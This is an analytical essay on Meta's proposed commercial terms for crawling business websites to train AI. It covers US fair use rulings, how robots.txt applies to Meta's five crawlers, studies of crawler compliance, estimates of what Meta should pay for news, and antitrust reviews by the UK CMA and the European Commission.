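In June 2025, Judge William Alsup, a federal judge in California, held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had made fair use of books by training on them. He did not excuse the company for building a permanent library of pirated copies. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*. Mills calls the sum a benchmark for developers that train on unlicensed material. That is misleading, because Anthropic's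 liability concerned the pirated library and Alsup had found the training lawful. The settlement also ended the case before an appeals court could review his ruling on training.

Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* two days after *Bartz*. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books, which it had downloaded from pirate collections. Chhabria ruled for Meta on fair use, but he thought training without permission would often be unlawful, because a model can flood the market with competing writing. The authors lost because they offered almost no evidence of such harm. A newspaper that could show readers turning from its articles to Meta AI's answers might do better.

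Chhabria also refused to count the licence fees that the authors said they had lost, because he considered the argument circular: a developer owes a fee only if its copying is not fair use. His ruling covered only the thirteen authors and did not decide a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them.

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit became the first appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. When Coffey wrote her letter three weeks later, the only appellate decision on the subject favoured copyright owners. Ross, a start-up, had built a legal search tool with material derived from the headnotes in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Headnotes are short summaries of the legal points in a court's opinion. The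 Third Circuit held that copyright protects Westlaw's headnotes and rejected Ross's fair use defence.

Interest groups have reacted very differently to the ruling. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, sees it as a warning to companies whose models generate text and images. Madigan writes for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use and argues that the judges misapplied the doctrine that denies protection when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

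The ruling may not apply as broadly as publishers hope. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) explains that Ross's tool answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. Unlike a chatbot, it did not write new text. Ross was also building a direct competitor to Westlaw. The court saw the dispute as a matter of ordinary copyright law, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*.

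Mills describes a much broader ruling, in which the Third Circuit ruled out fair use wherever a market for licensing the training data exists or is emerging. If later courts read the decision that way, it would help newspapers a great deal, because AI companies already pay some of them for their articles. That reading would also conflict with Chhabria's view of lost fees. But the Third Circuit covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, and its decisions do not bind judges in California, where Meta has its headquarters.

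The New York Times's suit against OpenAI may be a better guide because it concerns news itself. Walker notes that the suit survived a motion to dismiss in 2025. That ruling allowed the newspaper to pursue its claims but did not decide whether the training was fair use.

Coffey may prove right about some uses, such as an AI product that gives readers so much of an article that they don't need to visit the newspaper's site. But as of late 2026, no American court has gone as far as she does.

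### Why Meta would still want a licence

Maria Pallante heads the Association of American Publishers (AAP), a trade group for book, journal and education publishers. In AAP's *Publishers Demand That Meta Drop Onerous New Terms of Service* (2026), she argues that by seeking permission in its terms to use creative works in developing its products, Meta is implicitly admitting that it needs permission.

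This is good rhetoric but a weak legal argument. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the rap group 2 Live Crew had asked to license the song "Oh, Pretty Woman", was refused, and released its parody anyway. The Supreme Court did not hold the request against the group, because people might ask for permission simply to avoid a lawsuit. Meta could also argue that it was simply trying to avoid one.

Meta would have good reason to want that protection even if it expected to win on fair use. A copyright owner who licenses a work generally gives up the right to sue the licensee for infringement, as the Ninth Circuit explained in *Sun Microsystems v. Microsoft* (1999). If Meta kept within the licence, a court would never need to decide whether its use was fair.

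A licence could also shift the burden of proof. Meta has to prove fair use, which may require years of litigation and evidence about the market for each publisher's work. But in *Bourne v. Walt Disney* (1995), the Second Circuit held that when both sides accept that a licence exists and disagree only about its scope, the copyright owner has to prove that the copying was unauthorised. A newspaper might find that difficult if the licence covered something as vague as "advertising and business products", particularly since it can't see what Meta does with the copies.

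Permission would be even more valuable to Meta for pages that require a login. US law separately forbids getting around technical locks on copyrighted works without the owner's authority, and fair use may not be a defence. Canadian news publishers brought such claims against Anthropic in October 2026, according to Mills. If a newspaper made similar claims over a registration wall, Meta could cite the clause on test credentials and argue that the newspaper had authorised it to log in.

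Anthropic's settlement came to about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books, whereas the revised terms would have cost Meta nothing. The legal experts cited in Slashdot's *Meta May Use Sweeping New Commercial TOS to Avoid Millions* (2026) warned that the terms could undermine publishers' lucrative AI licensing deals. Meta would have little reason to buy articles that it could already copy for free. It could also cite the free permissions as evidence that news articles have little value as training data, and so that its copying does little harm to the market. That argument might help Meta even against publishers that had never accepted the terms.

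## Whether publishers could refuse by blocking Meta's crawlers

When publishers complained that they had no choice, Meta replied that they could still block its crawlers with robots.txt, the text file in which a website asks named crawlers to stay away. Slashdot quotes an Ars Technica report in which a Meta spokesperson said the company had no plans to use the revised terms as a legal basis for ignoring such files. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *メタ、商用利用規約の改定を保留したまま報道機関と協議 改定案は2027年初めに提示* (2026) that Meta repeated the point on November 18, after pausing the terms, and said it follows robots.txt in the way its guide for website owners describes.

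The News/Media Alliance objected in its letter that the terms did not oblige Meta to obey robots.txt, and that publishers could not block Meta's crawlers without damaging their advertising. It was right about the terms but overstated the risk to advertising, because a publisher can block each crawler separately.

### Meta's five crawlers

Meta's guide lists five crawlers, each with its own name for use in robots.txt.

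| Crawler | Purpose, according to Meta | Obeys robots.txt? | Stated exceptions | What a publisher loses by blocking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FacebookExternalHit | Collects the title, description and thumbnail image of pages that people share on Meta's apps | Usually | Security and integrity checks, such as looking for malware | Link previews |
| Meta-WebIndexer | Improves the search results in Meta AI | Yes | None | Help with getting cited and linked to in Meta AI's answers |
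| Meta-ExternalAds | Improves advertising and other business-related products and services | Yes | None | Working ads, according to the Alliance; Meta mentions no loss |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | Trains foundation AI models and improves products by indexing content directly | Yes | None | Meta mentions no loss, though some products may rely on the index |
| Meta-ExternalFetcher | Opens single links at a user's request, and helps Meta evaluate and improve AI agents | Not reliably | Any page that a user has asked for | Visits by Meta's AI on behalf of users |

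The "yes" entries are an inference from Meta's instructions. Meta tells website owners they can block a crawler by adding a disallow line for it, and mentions exceptions only for FacebookExternalHit and Meta-ExternalFetcher.

The exception for Meta-ExternalFetcher matters more to publishers. Meta can fairly say that a program opening a page for a user acts like a browser, which has never had to check robots.txt. But a browser shows the reader the newspaper's ads and subscription offers, while an AI assistant may pass on only the facts. Meta also connects this crawler with "evaluating and improving agentic AI capabilities", so some of the copying that can bypass robots.txt helps Meta develop its own products.

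### What blocking would do to advertising

Coffey's claim that ads generally need Meta's advertising crawler is plausible. Meta reviews the page an ad links to as well as the ad itself, so a publisher that blocked that crawler could have trouble getting its ads approved.

However, Meta does not say in its guide that ads stop working without Meta-ExternalAds, and Coffey cites no evidence that they do. Link previews come from FacebookExternalHit, so a newspaper might be able to block Meta-ExternalAds and still pay to promote an article with its headline and picture. The ads might then reach less suitable readers, because Meta would know less about the page. A publisher could test this by blocking the crawler for two weeks and comparing the cost per click.

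Few websites seem to have blocked the meta-externalads crawler. Dark Visitors, a company that tracks crawlers, reported in July 2026 on its page *What is meta-externalads?* that 1 percent of top websites blocked it. The rate may be low because blocking harmed advertising, or because most website owners had never heard of the crawler.

Coffey goes further and writes that publishers cannot practically block Meta's crawlers without hurting their ability to promote their work. That claim is too broad, because Meta mentions no advertising penalty for blocking Meta-ExternalAgent, the only one of the five crawlers that it says it uses to train foundation models.

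Other companies give publishers a harder choice, because a website that blocks a multipurpose bot to prevent training may also disappear from search results. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a way for websites to set conditions and prices for AI access, reports that such bots make more than a third of classified crawler requests. Meta mostly avoids this problem by giving its crawlers separate names, although Meta-ExternalAgent combines training with indexing.

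### A file that refuses AI training

Suppose a local newspaper wants link previews and advertising from Meta but does not want Meta to train AI on its articles. It could put these lines in its robots.txt file:

```
User-agent: facebookexternalhit
User-agent: meta-externalads
Allow: /

User-agent: meta-externalagent
User-agent: meta-webindexer
User-agent: meta-externalfetcher
Disallow: /
```

A crawler finds the group of lines containing its name and follows the rule below the name. The slash stands for the whole site. The newspaper could also set different rules for parts of its site. This works because, as *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) notes, the longest matching rule takes precedence under RFC 9309, the technical standard for robots.txt. If the newspaper added `Disallow: /archive/` to the upper group, the preview and advertising crawlers should read everything except the archive.

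The newspaper blocks Meta-WebIndexer and Meta-ExternalFetcher as a precaution. Meta says these crawlers help improve Meta AI and its agents, but it does not say that it trains models on the pages they collect. A newspaper that wanted Meta AI to cite it could move Meta-WebIndexer to the upper group.

If a publisher blocks Meta-ExternalAgent in its robots.txt file and Meta follows its own guide, the crawler will stop visiting within about 24 hours. Readers who share an article will still see its headline and picture, and Meta-ExternalFetcher may still open an article when a user asks for it. The file does not remove anything Meta has already copied, and it does not cover articles that other websites republish.

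The main weakness of blocking is that it controls which crawler may collect a page but not what Meta does with the copy. Suppose a newspaper pays to promote an investigation into the local hospital, and Meta-ExternalAds copies the full text. The crawling clause gave Meta permission to use content from the website, whichever crawler collected it. As Meta's critics read the first version, Meta could have used that copy to train Meta AI, so blocking Meta-ExternalAgent would have achieved very little.

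The amended terms limited Meta to advertising and business products, so Coffey overstates the case when she writes that the terms put no limit on the use of pages from the advertising crawler. Meta could still have tried to use the investigation to improve an AI agent it offers to companies.

This newspaper buys ads, so it has also accepted the Self-Serve Ad Terms. It is therefore refusing training in its robots.txt file while permitting it in a contract that remains in force.

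Meta's guide does not promise to keep the copies separate. It says the advertising crawler serves "use cases such as" improving advertising, which allows for other uses. A more precise signal would help, such as the one devised by the internet company Cloudflare. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* describes it as an extra line in robots.txt that states separate preferences for search, AI input and AI training. Meta's guide does not mention Cloudflare's signal, and says Meta favours industry-standard methods over alternatives such as "NoAI" tags.

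### Practice, policy and duty

Meta's crawlers may well obey robots.txt today, but Meta could change that practice without telling anyone. The guide and the spokespeople's assurances amount to a published policy. Meta can rewrite that policy too, but if it secretly ignored it, it could face a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices in the United States. A contractual duty would give publishers more protection, because they could sue Meta themselves for a breach, and Meta would have to publish new terms before it could stop complying.

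The revised terms did not require Meta to obey robots.txt, as the News/Media Alliance points out. Meta could have added this requirement in one sentence stating that the permission to crawl did not cover pages blocked by robots.txt. Coffey argues that if Meta's public statements are true, it should not mind putting such commitments in the contract.

Meta could have written a promise into the clause with exceptions for malfunctioning crawlers and malware checks. The drafting would not have been difficult, because its guide already contains the exceptions. Meta might reasonably have worried about an unqualified promise, which could turn every crawler malfunction into a breach of contract with the many businesses bound by the terms, and it would want to keep its exception for malware checks.

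### How well crawlers obey

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested whether crawlers obey robots.txt files in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*. In early 2025 they placed four versions of the file on a busy website at their university, Duke, for two weeks each. The mildest version disallowed only a few addresses. The others set a 30-second wait between requests, allowed crawlers into only one section, or disallowed the entire site. The two strictest versions exempted eight crawlers, most of them from search engines.

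During the total ban, a crawler's score was the share of its requests that went to robots.txt itself, which it was still allowed to read. OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot requested nothing else and so scored 1, while ByteDance's Bytespider scored 0.03 and Apple's Applebot 0.04. Across all types of bot, average compliance fell from 0.62 for the 30-second wait to 0.26 for the total ban.

Meta's FacebookExternalHit scored 0.92 for complying with the wait, 0.28 for keeping to one section and 0.38 for obeying the ban. More than 60 percent of its requests during the ban were for pages that robots.txt disallowed. This is poor compliance, but it should not worry publishers too much, since most of them want the previews. Some of the visits may also have been security checks, for which Meta reserves the right to bypass robots.txt. Kim and colleagues recorded that Meta had not promised that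 this crawler would obey the file.

The study is much less useful on AI training. Meta-ExternalAgent was the fifth most active bot across the 36 websites the researchers monitored, with 12,837 visits in 40 days, compared with 9,103 for Google's main crawler. But their table of compliance scores for individual bots includes only one Meta crawler, the one publishers have least reason to block. It omits Meta-ExternalAgent, Meta-ExternalAds, Meta-WebIndexer and Meta-ExternalFetcher.

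Other research suggests better compliance by AI companies in general. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier, smaller test in which seven AI bots visited a website. The six whose operators had promised to respect robots.txt did so, while Bytespider, whose operator had made no such promise, ignored the file. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites work showing that major AI crawlers generally respect robots.txt, but also a study that found only moderate compliance.

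All these results need some caution. The Duke experiment used one university website, which may attract different crawlers from a newspaper, and it took place more than a year before the current version of Meta's guide, dated May 2026. Some crawlers also react slowly. In a separate check, the researchers found that fewer than 40 percent of AI assistants and AI search crawlers reread the file within a week.

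The researchers also had to identify bots mostly by the names they gave, which anyone can fake. If another company's scraper called itself Meta-ExternalAgent, a newspaper might wrongly blame Meta for ignoring its rules. An older version of Meta's guide explained how to check whether a request came from Meta's network, but the May 2026 version omits these instructions. PPC Land, a news site about online marketing, reports that the check works but that small publishers without tools to analyse their server records are at a disadvantage.

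Even if one of Meta's crawlers never requested a page it was blocked from, that would not show what Meta did with copies made by another of its crawlers.

### Whether the terms could override robots.txt

The lawyers who reviewed the amended terms for Nieman Lab warned that the terms could supersede robots.txt files, according to the report that Heer quotes. Without a contract, a refusal in robots.txt has some legal value. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a writer sued Google for showing stored copies of his web pages. A federal court in Nevada held that he had given Google an implied licence, partly because he knew how to opt out with a line of code and chose not to. If a newspaper blocks Meta-ExternalAgent, it is much harder for Meta to argue that the newspaper consented by not objecting.

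In December 2025, however, Judge Sidney Stein, a federal judge in New York, ruled that robots.txt does not count as a technical protection that is illegal to get around. He dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had broken the law by ignoring the file, which he compared to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass.

The crawling clause would have given Meta an express licence, which is harder to defeat. If Meta ignored a newspaper's robots.txt file and the newspaper sued, Meta could reply that the newspaper had authorised the crawling by contract and had merely stated a preference in robots.txt. It could add that the clause made no exception for robots.txt, and that under section 7, businesses that objected were to stop using Meta's products.

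The newspaper would have a good answer, because the clause does not mention robots.txt and Meta publicly told publishers they could use it to opt out. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Thomas Drayage* (1968), the California Supreme Court held that judges may consider evidence from outside a contract to decide what its words mean, if the words can bear that meaning. A judge could read permission to "crawl" as permission to crawl in the usual way, which includes respecting robots.txt. The newspaper's refusal also names a particular crawler, while the clause covers automated software in general.

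The newspaper's reading seems the better one as long as Meta stands by its assurances, but Meta could withdraw them without changing the contract. According to the Ars Technica report that Slashdot quotes, news organisations wondered whether Meta's position would change if courts held that training AI on news articles is fair use. Meta would then have less to fear from copyright claims, and a broad permission to crawl would help it answer any remaining objection to how it had obtained the articles.

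### Unnamed crawlers and paywalls

The terms did not restrict Meta to the five crawlers in its guide, which covers only the company's "most common" ones, and they also let contractors do the crawling. A newspaper can't name a crawler it doesn't know about, but it can use an asterisk in robots.txt to set a rule for every crawler that the file doesn't name. If that rule closed the whole site, the newspaper would have to list each search engine and other service it wanted to admit.

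This works only if the crawler obeys. A crawler can also present itself as an ordinary browser, which makes it hard to distinguish from a reader. Of the 19,250 different browser and bot identifiers in Kim and colleagues' data, only 405 belonged to known bots. Coffey complains that the terms contain no promise to use only identified crawlers, though she does not accuse Meta of disguising its crawlers.

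Paywalls raise a different problem, because robots.txt has no rule about logging in. A newspaper could block Meta's crawlers from its subscriber pages, but Meta might still have tried to use its test credentials there. To register an account, Meta would probably have to accept the newspaper's terms, which often forbid automated copying. It would then have agreed to a contract prohibiting the copying that its other contract allowed, and the crawling clause does not specify which should prevail.

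Besides asking Meta not to crawl its site, a newspaper can set its server to refuse requests from Meta-ExternalAgent, or pay a security company to do it. As quoted, the clause authorises Meta to crawl but does not require a business to deliver its pages, so a technical block would probably not breach it. Blocking Meta's whole network would also stop link previews, and might not stop a contractor that uses a different network.

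## The argument about market power and payment for news

Coffey argues that Meta can demand publishers' journalism for nothing because the audience on its platforms is too large for them to give up. In her account, this leaves Meta with less reason to pay for news, which harms the market in which AI companies buy it. Meta then uses the journalism to build products that take readers, advertisers and licensing customers from the publishers, who earn less and so employ fewer reporters. She calls Meta's conduct "an exercise of market power" and anticompetitive. The only figure she offers is an estimate that Meta already owes US publishers $1.9 billion a year.

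### How much publishers depend on Meta

The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism reported in January 2025 that visits to news sites from Facebook had fallen by about two-thirds in two years. Some of the decline was Meta's doing. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) bases its conclusion on 5.2 million Facebook posts from 40 news organisations. A typical publisher would therefore lose fewer readers by leaving Facebook now than it once would have. But Meta was able to cut publishers' audience without asking them, which suggests that Meta holds the power.

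Canada offers a better test because Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram there in August 2023 rather than pay publishers under a new law. According to the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, Canadian outlets lost about 85 percent of their engagement on the two platforms and did not make it up elsewhere in the first year. Reuters reported that Canadians' use of Facebook hardly changed in the first weeks of the ban. Most engagement with news now happens on YouTube and TikTok, according to *News Canadians Actually See* (2026), which draws on nearly nine million posts by 856 Canadian news organisations.

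This supports Coffey's first step better than anything in her letter. The publishers lost a great deal when they and Facebook parted, while Meta lost little, so Meta could hold out much longer in a negotiation. But Canadian publishers carried on without Facebook, so it is an exaggeration to say that publishers cannot leave.

### The $1.9 billion estimate

The figure comes from *Paying for News* (Holder, Mateen and colleagues, 2023), a working paper by four economists and media scholars. The paper estimates what Google and Facebook would pay US publishers if Congress passed the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, a bill that would let publishers bargain as a group. Congress has not passed the bill, so "owes" refers to the likely result of a hypothetical negotiation, and Meta does not legally owe this money.

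The calculation for Facebook starts from the $53 billion of advertising revenue that Meta attributed to users in the United States and Canada in 2022. The researchers took 59 percent of this as Facebook's share, leaving out Instagram, and 94 percent of the remainder as the US share. They then assumed that news earned Facebook money in proportion to the time people spent on it, which they put at 13.2 percent:

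```
$53bn × 0.59 × 0.94 × 0.132 = $3.88bn
$3.88bn × 0.50              = $1.94bn
```

The last line gives publishers half. (The paper rounds the first result to $3.8 billion in its text and misprints it as $4.5 billion in a footnote, but the mistake doesn't affect the final figure.)

Holder and colleagues also give estimates for publishers getting 40 percent instead (about $1.5 billion) or 30 percent (about $1.2 billion). They don't vary the share of time spent on news, which affects the result more. The table varies both shares.

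| Share of Facebook use that is news | Publishers get 50% | Publishers get 40% | Publishers get 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, from Facebook's own figure for daily use | $2.94bn | $2.35bn | $1.76bn |
| 13.2%, from the survey the paper relies on | $1.94bn | $1.55bn | $1.16bn |
| 5.3%, from a study of Canadian posts | $0.78bn | $0.62bn | $0.47bn |
| 3%, Meta's upper limit for news links in the feed | $0.44bn | $0.35bn | $0.26bn |

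The first three shares appear in the paper, which describes 13.2 percent as "slightly higher" than 5.3 percent, though it is two and a half times as high. The percentages measure different things, since the Canadian study counted reactions to posts and Meta counts what people see, but the range shows how uncertain the $1.9 billion figure is.

The 13.2 percent looks too high for 2026, and probably for 2022. It comes from a survey for an experiment in which economists paid people to give up Facebook for four weeks before the November 2018 US midterms. People follow the news more closely before an election, and the survey predates the cuts in visibility that Talaga and colleagues measured. Holder and colleagues knew that Facebook had reduced news, but said they lacked the data to include the effect.

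The equal split has some support. Bargaining theory often predicts one when two parties create value together. The researchers also searched a database of licences for comparable deals and found six, signed between 1997 and 2007, in which publishers received 40 to 50 percent of the revenue. But those licensees were distributing the publishers' content, whereas Facebook mostly shows a headline and a link. Hal Singer, an economist the paper cites, thinks publishers should get the whole $3.8 billion.

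A bigger problem is the assumption that news is a "must-have" for Facebook, which the company would rather pay for than lose. If people who found no news in their feeds looked at holiday photographs instead, Facebook would still show them ads. If three-quarters of the time spent on news moved to other posts, news would add only about $970 million to Facebook's revenue, and half of that is $485 million. Meta's behaviour in Canada suggests that it does not regard news as a must-have.

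Holder and colleagues also write that any payment should be reduced by the value publishers already get from Facebook, such as visits to their sites. They could not estimate this value reliably for the United States, so they did not subtract it.

Coffey correctly notes in a footnote that the estimate was made "before accounting for AI", but this limits its support for her argument more than she acknowledges. The researchers valued headlines and previews in Facebook's feed, many of which publishers post themselves. They did not value full articles on publishers' own sites, which the revised terms concerned. The paper may show that Meta has underpaid for news in the past, but it can't show what the crawling clause would have cost publishers.

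### Meta's view of what news is worth

Meta has its own study, *Meta and the News* (2023), by Jeffrey Eisenach of the consulting firm NERA, who acknowledges Meta's financial support. Meta announced the study in *New Analysis Shows News Industry Reaps Considerable Economic Benefit from Facebook* (2023). It said that posts with links to news articles made up less than 3 percent of what people see in their feeds worldwide, and that the share of adults using Facebook for news had fallen from 45 percent in 2016 to 30 percent in 2022.

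The study mainly argues that other content can easily replace news, so Facebook would lose little engagement without it. It concludes, in a passage quoted by Tobitt of the trade publication Press Gazette, that what Meta would pay for news is "in most cases, zero". Publishers supposedly benefit more, by between 1 and 1.5 percent of their revenue, according to The Magazine Manager's *Meta's Media Meter*. Eisenach infers that publishers don't need Facebook either, and that it therefore cannot impose unreasonable terms on them.

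The 3 percent figure is a worldwide average that counts only posts with links to articles. It misses screenshots of front pages and arguments about the election among people who have read the same story. Michigan Ross' *New Study Explores How Meta Profits On News Providers* describes research by Yu Song and Puneet Manchanda of the University of Michigan on how news affects engagement and the other content that users create. Song and Manchanda found that news benefits Facebook economically. News could therefore be worth more to Meta than its share of the feed suggests, though still much less than $3.8 billion.

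Each side's research is a little awkward for its own case. If Facebook needed news, publishers would have strong bargaining power and Coffey would have less reason to complain of duress. Publishers couldn't easily use that power together, though, because competitors who agree to boycott a customer risk breaking antitrust law. Meta can hardly claim that news is worth nothing to it while asking for permission to copy whole news sites.

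Eisenach wrote in March 2023, soon after Meta stopped paying US publishers for news in 2022. Meta had committed around $105 million to three-year deals with them in 2019, according to an Axios report that Holder and colleagues cite. Of this, more than $20 million went to The New York Times and more than $10 million to The Wall Street Journal. AI has since given Meta a new reason to buy news.

### What AI companies pay

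Meta agreed in October 2024 to pay Reuters so that Meta AI could use its reporting to answer questions about the news. In December 2025 it announced similar deals with CNN, Fox News, USA Today, Le Monde, the magazine publisher People Inc. and several others. Meta AI can draw on their stories and link to them. Meta did not disclose what it pays.

Prices for some other deals have come out, mostly through press reports:

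| Buyer | Publisher | Date | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | News Corp | May 2024 | More than $250 million over five years, partly in credits |
| OpenAI | Dotdash Meredith, now People Inc. | May 2024 | At least $16 million a year |
| Amazon | The New York Times | May 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year |
| Meta | News Corp | March 2026 | Up to $50 million a year |

These four deals come to roughly $140 million a year. Coffey calls the licensing market "robust", which is fair for publishers of this size. A small-town weekly has nothing comparable to sell on its own. It may be able to join a collective scheme, such as the one the Alliance arranged in 2025 with the start-up ProRata. ProRata shares half its revenue with publishers, but the income depends on how many people use its products.

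Recent history suggests that a free licence in the Commercial Terms would not have ended deals like these. Large publishers commonly advertise subscriptions on Facebook, so when Meta agreed to pay a group of companies in December 2025, some of them had probably already let it crawl their sites under the Self-Serve Ad Terms.

One reason for Meta to make paid deals is that they provide things a crawler can't reliably collect, such as subscriber-only articles, a well-organised feed of new stories and the publisher's cooperation. After the October amendment, Meta would also have needed some other basis for using news in a consumer chatbot.

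Even so, a free licence could push prices down. Suppose a publisher's articles are worth $10 million a year to Meta, and supplying them costs the publisher nothing. If Meta gets none of that value without a deal, an equal split gives the publisher $5 million. If the terms already give Meta $6 million of the value for free, only $4 million is left to bargain over. They would still make a deal, but the publisher would get $2 million, less than half as much. Holder and colleagues use the same bargaining theory, and it supports Coffey on this point.

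The numbers are invented, and the real effect depends on how much of an article's value Meta could extract under the clause. It would probably have been large under the first version and much smaller under the amended one. Meta's terms would have given other AI companies no rights, so publishers could still have sold to them. But if publishers had accepted the clause, a company such as Google, which also has business customers everywhere, might have wanted to write its own.

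### Competing products and fewer reporters

There is good evidence that AI answers can take readers away from websites, although most of it concerns Google. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google search produced an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits, compared with 15 percent when there was no summary. Meta AI may have a similar effect on people who ask it about the news. However, this part of Coffey's argument fits the first version of the terms much better than the amended one.

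Meta has competed with newspapers for advertising for years without crawling their articles. Better-targeted ads might win it a few more of a local paper's advertisers, but nobody has measured how much the crawled pages would help.

The last step, that lower income leads to less reporting, is the best supported in general. Milena Djourelova, Ruben Durante and Gregory Martin studied the spread of Craigslist, the free classified advertising site, across the United States. Newspapers that had relied heavily on classified ads cut more newsroom staff after Craigslist arrived in their area, and covered politics less. About 200 US counties now have no newspaper, according to research cited by Holder and colleagues.

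It is unclear how much of this to blame on Meta. Holder and colleagues chart newspaper revenue as a share of the economy and point to a steep drop from 2004 to 2006, mostly in advertising. Facebook did not open to the general public until September 2006. It has taken a large share of advertising since then, but newspapers were already in serious trouble. Whether reporters would have lost their jobs because of the crawling clause depends almost entirely on how much licensing income publishers would have lost, and most local papers currently earn almost none.

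### Why US antitrust law is a poor fit

Coffey calls Meta's conduct anticompetitive without naming a law it breaks. The obvious candidate is section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute on monopolies. Under section 2, a plaintiff must prove that a company has monopoly power in a particular market, and that it gained or kept that power by shutting out competitors rather than by offering a better product.

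Meta recently won on the first part. In November 2025 James Boasberg, a federal judge in Washington, held that the Federal Trade Commission had not proved that Meta currently has a monopoly in personal social networking, largely because TikTok and YouTube compete for the same users. The commission appealed. Publishers could propose a different market, such as one for reaching readers through social media, but TikTok and YouTube would be competitors there too.

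Even a monopolist may usually drive a hard bargain. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court said that charging monopoly prices is not unlawful by itself. Demanding free content from businesses that need the monopolist's service looks like another way of charging a monopoly price. It may be unfair to the publishers, but American courts require harm to competition.

The publishers' most promising theory is probably reciprocal dealing, in which a company with power over one product makes customers supply it with something else in return. Penske Media, the owner of Rolling Stone, sued Google in September 2025 partly on this basis, arguing that publishers have to let Google use their articles in AI summaries if they want to appear in its search results. A newspaper could argue that Meta demands its articles in return for a Page. It would have to prove that Meta has enough power over Pages,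 and that the exchange harms competition in some second market. As evidence of that harm, it might point to rival AI developers, which have to pay for news that Meta would get for free.

UK and EU law are more favourable to publishers because both expressly treat "unfair trading conditions" imposed by a dominant company as a possible abuse. A regulator can act against such a company for exploiting the businesses that depend on it, without having to show that it drove out a rival.

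The European Court of Justice considered a similar demand in *BRT v. SABAM* (1974). SABAM, a Belgian society that collected royalties for songwriters, required its members to hand over all their copyrights, including those in future songs. The court said that such a condition could be unfair, depending on whether it went further than the society needed to do its job. Under that test, Meta could easily justify fetching a page to make a link preview, but would find it harder to justify requiring a newspaper with a Facebook Page to let Meta use the newspaper's whole site, and all future articles, to improve Meta's advertising products.

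In 2019 Germany's competition authority found that Facebook had abused its dominance through terms that made people accept the collection of their data from other websites to have an account. That case involved personal data and German law, but the complaint was much like Coffey's, because in both people had to agree to something unrelated to the service or go without it.

### The UK investigation

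The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation into Meta's terms on October 30, 2026. The CMA will first assess whether Meta holds a dominant position in one or more UK markets, according to its *Suspected abuse of a dominant position in relation to Meta’s commercial terms* (2026). If so, it will assess whether Meta's existing terms, or revisions to them, abuse that position under Chapter II of the Competition Act 1998.

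The case covers Meta's existing terms, so Meta can't end it just by abandoning the revision. The CMA refers broadly to the commercial terms for businesses that use Meta's services, so it may also look at the crawling permission that advertisers have already given.

The CMA needed only reasonable grounds for suspicion to open the case. It stresses that it has not decided whether Meta broke the law. Stanciuc (2026), in *CMA opens Meta investigation over use of publishers’ content for AI*, quotes Meta as welcoming "the opportunity to explain our approach".

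The CMA plans to gather information quickly from Meta and others between October 2026 and January 2027, though it says the dates may change. It can then close the case or, if it provisionally thinks that Meta broke the law, issue a statement of objections, to which Meta may reply before a final decision. Fines could reach 10 percent of turnover (Rijo, 2026, *Meta faces UK probe over planned terms to use publishers' content*).

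The CMA (2026) says in its press release that it heard concerns from Britain's News Media Association and from the Movement for an Open Web, a group of publishers and digital advertisers. The CMA worries that the terms could let Meta use content from the websites of thousands of UK businesses, including in AI features, without giving those businesses a choice. It may also impose interim measures, which are temporary orders to prevent significant damage or protect the public interest. It has less reason to do so while the revised terms are on hold, but would be much more likely to if Meta tried to bring them into force before the case ended.

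Proving dominance will take work, but the CMA can start from an earlier case, which it opened in June 2021 over Meta's use of advertisers' data. *Investigation into Meta's use of data* (CMA, 2023) records that the CMA suspected Meta was dominant in digital display advertising, such as the picture and video ads in a Facebook feed, but never made a final finding because it accepted binding promises from Meta instead. That settlement took 29 months, so publishers hoping for a quick ruling may be disappointed, although a settlement with a proper opt-out might suit them better than a fine paid to the government.

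The CMA has newer, more flexible powers over digital companies, but it can use them fully only against those it has designated as having "strategic market status". It has designated Google for search. In June 2026, it required Google to let publishers opt out of having their material used in AI Overviews or to train its models, according to the British Copyright Council's *Tender steps in the right direction*. Google must also credit publishers and link to them clearly when it uses their content in AI results.

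Meta has no such status, so the CMA can't write similar rules for it. The CMA's board will consider its next proposals for designation in spring 2027. Until then the CMA has to prove an abuse or persuade Meta to offer changes.

### The complaints to the European Commission

The Movement for an Open Web also complained to the European Commission, the EU's competition enforcer. Both complaints became public on October 22, the day Coffey wrote to Zuckerberg. *Publishers, advertisers ask EU and U.K. regulators to suspend Meta terms* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the group asked the regulators to suspend the terms while they investigated. The group's co-founder, Tim Cowen, argued that businesses have no real choice about using Meta and would be signing away their content "with no means of opting out". Meta repeated its assurance about robots.txt.

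The European Publishers Council and two German publishers' associations, BDZV and MVFP, had also objected to the terms. The Commission said it would assess the complaint under its normal procedures, which allow it to take years or to reject the complaint.

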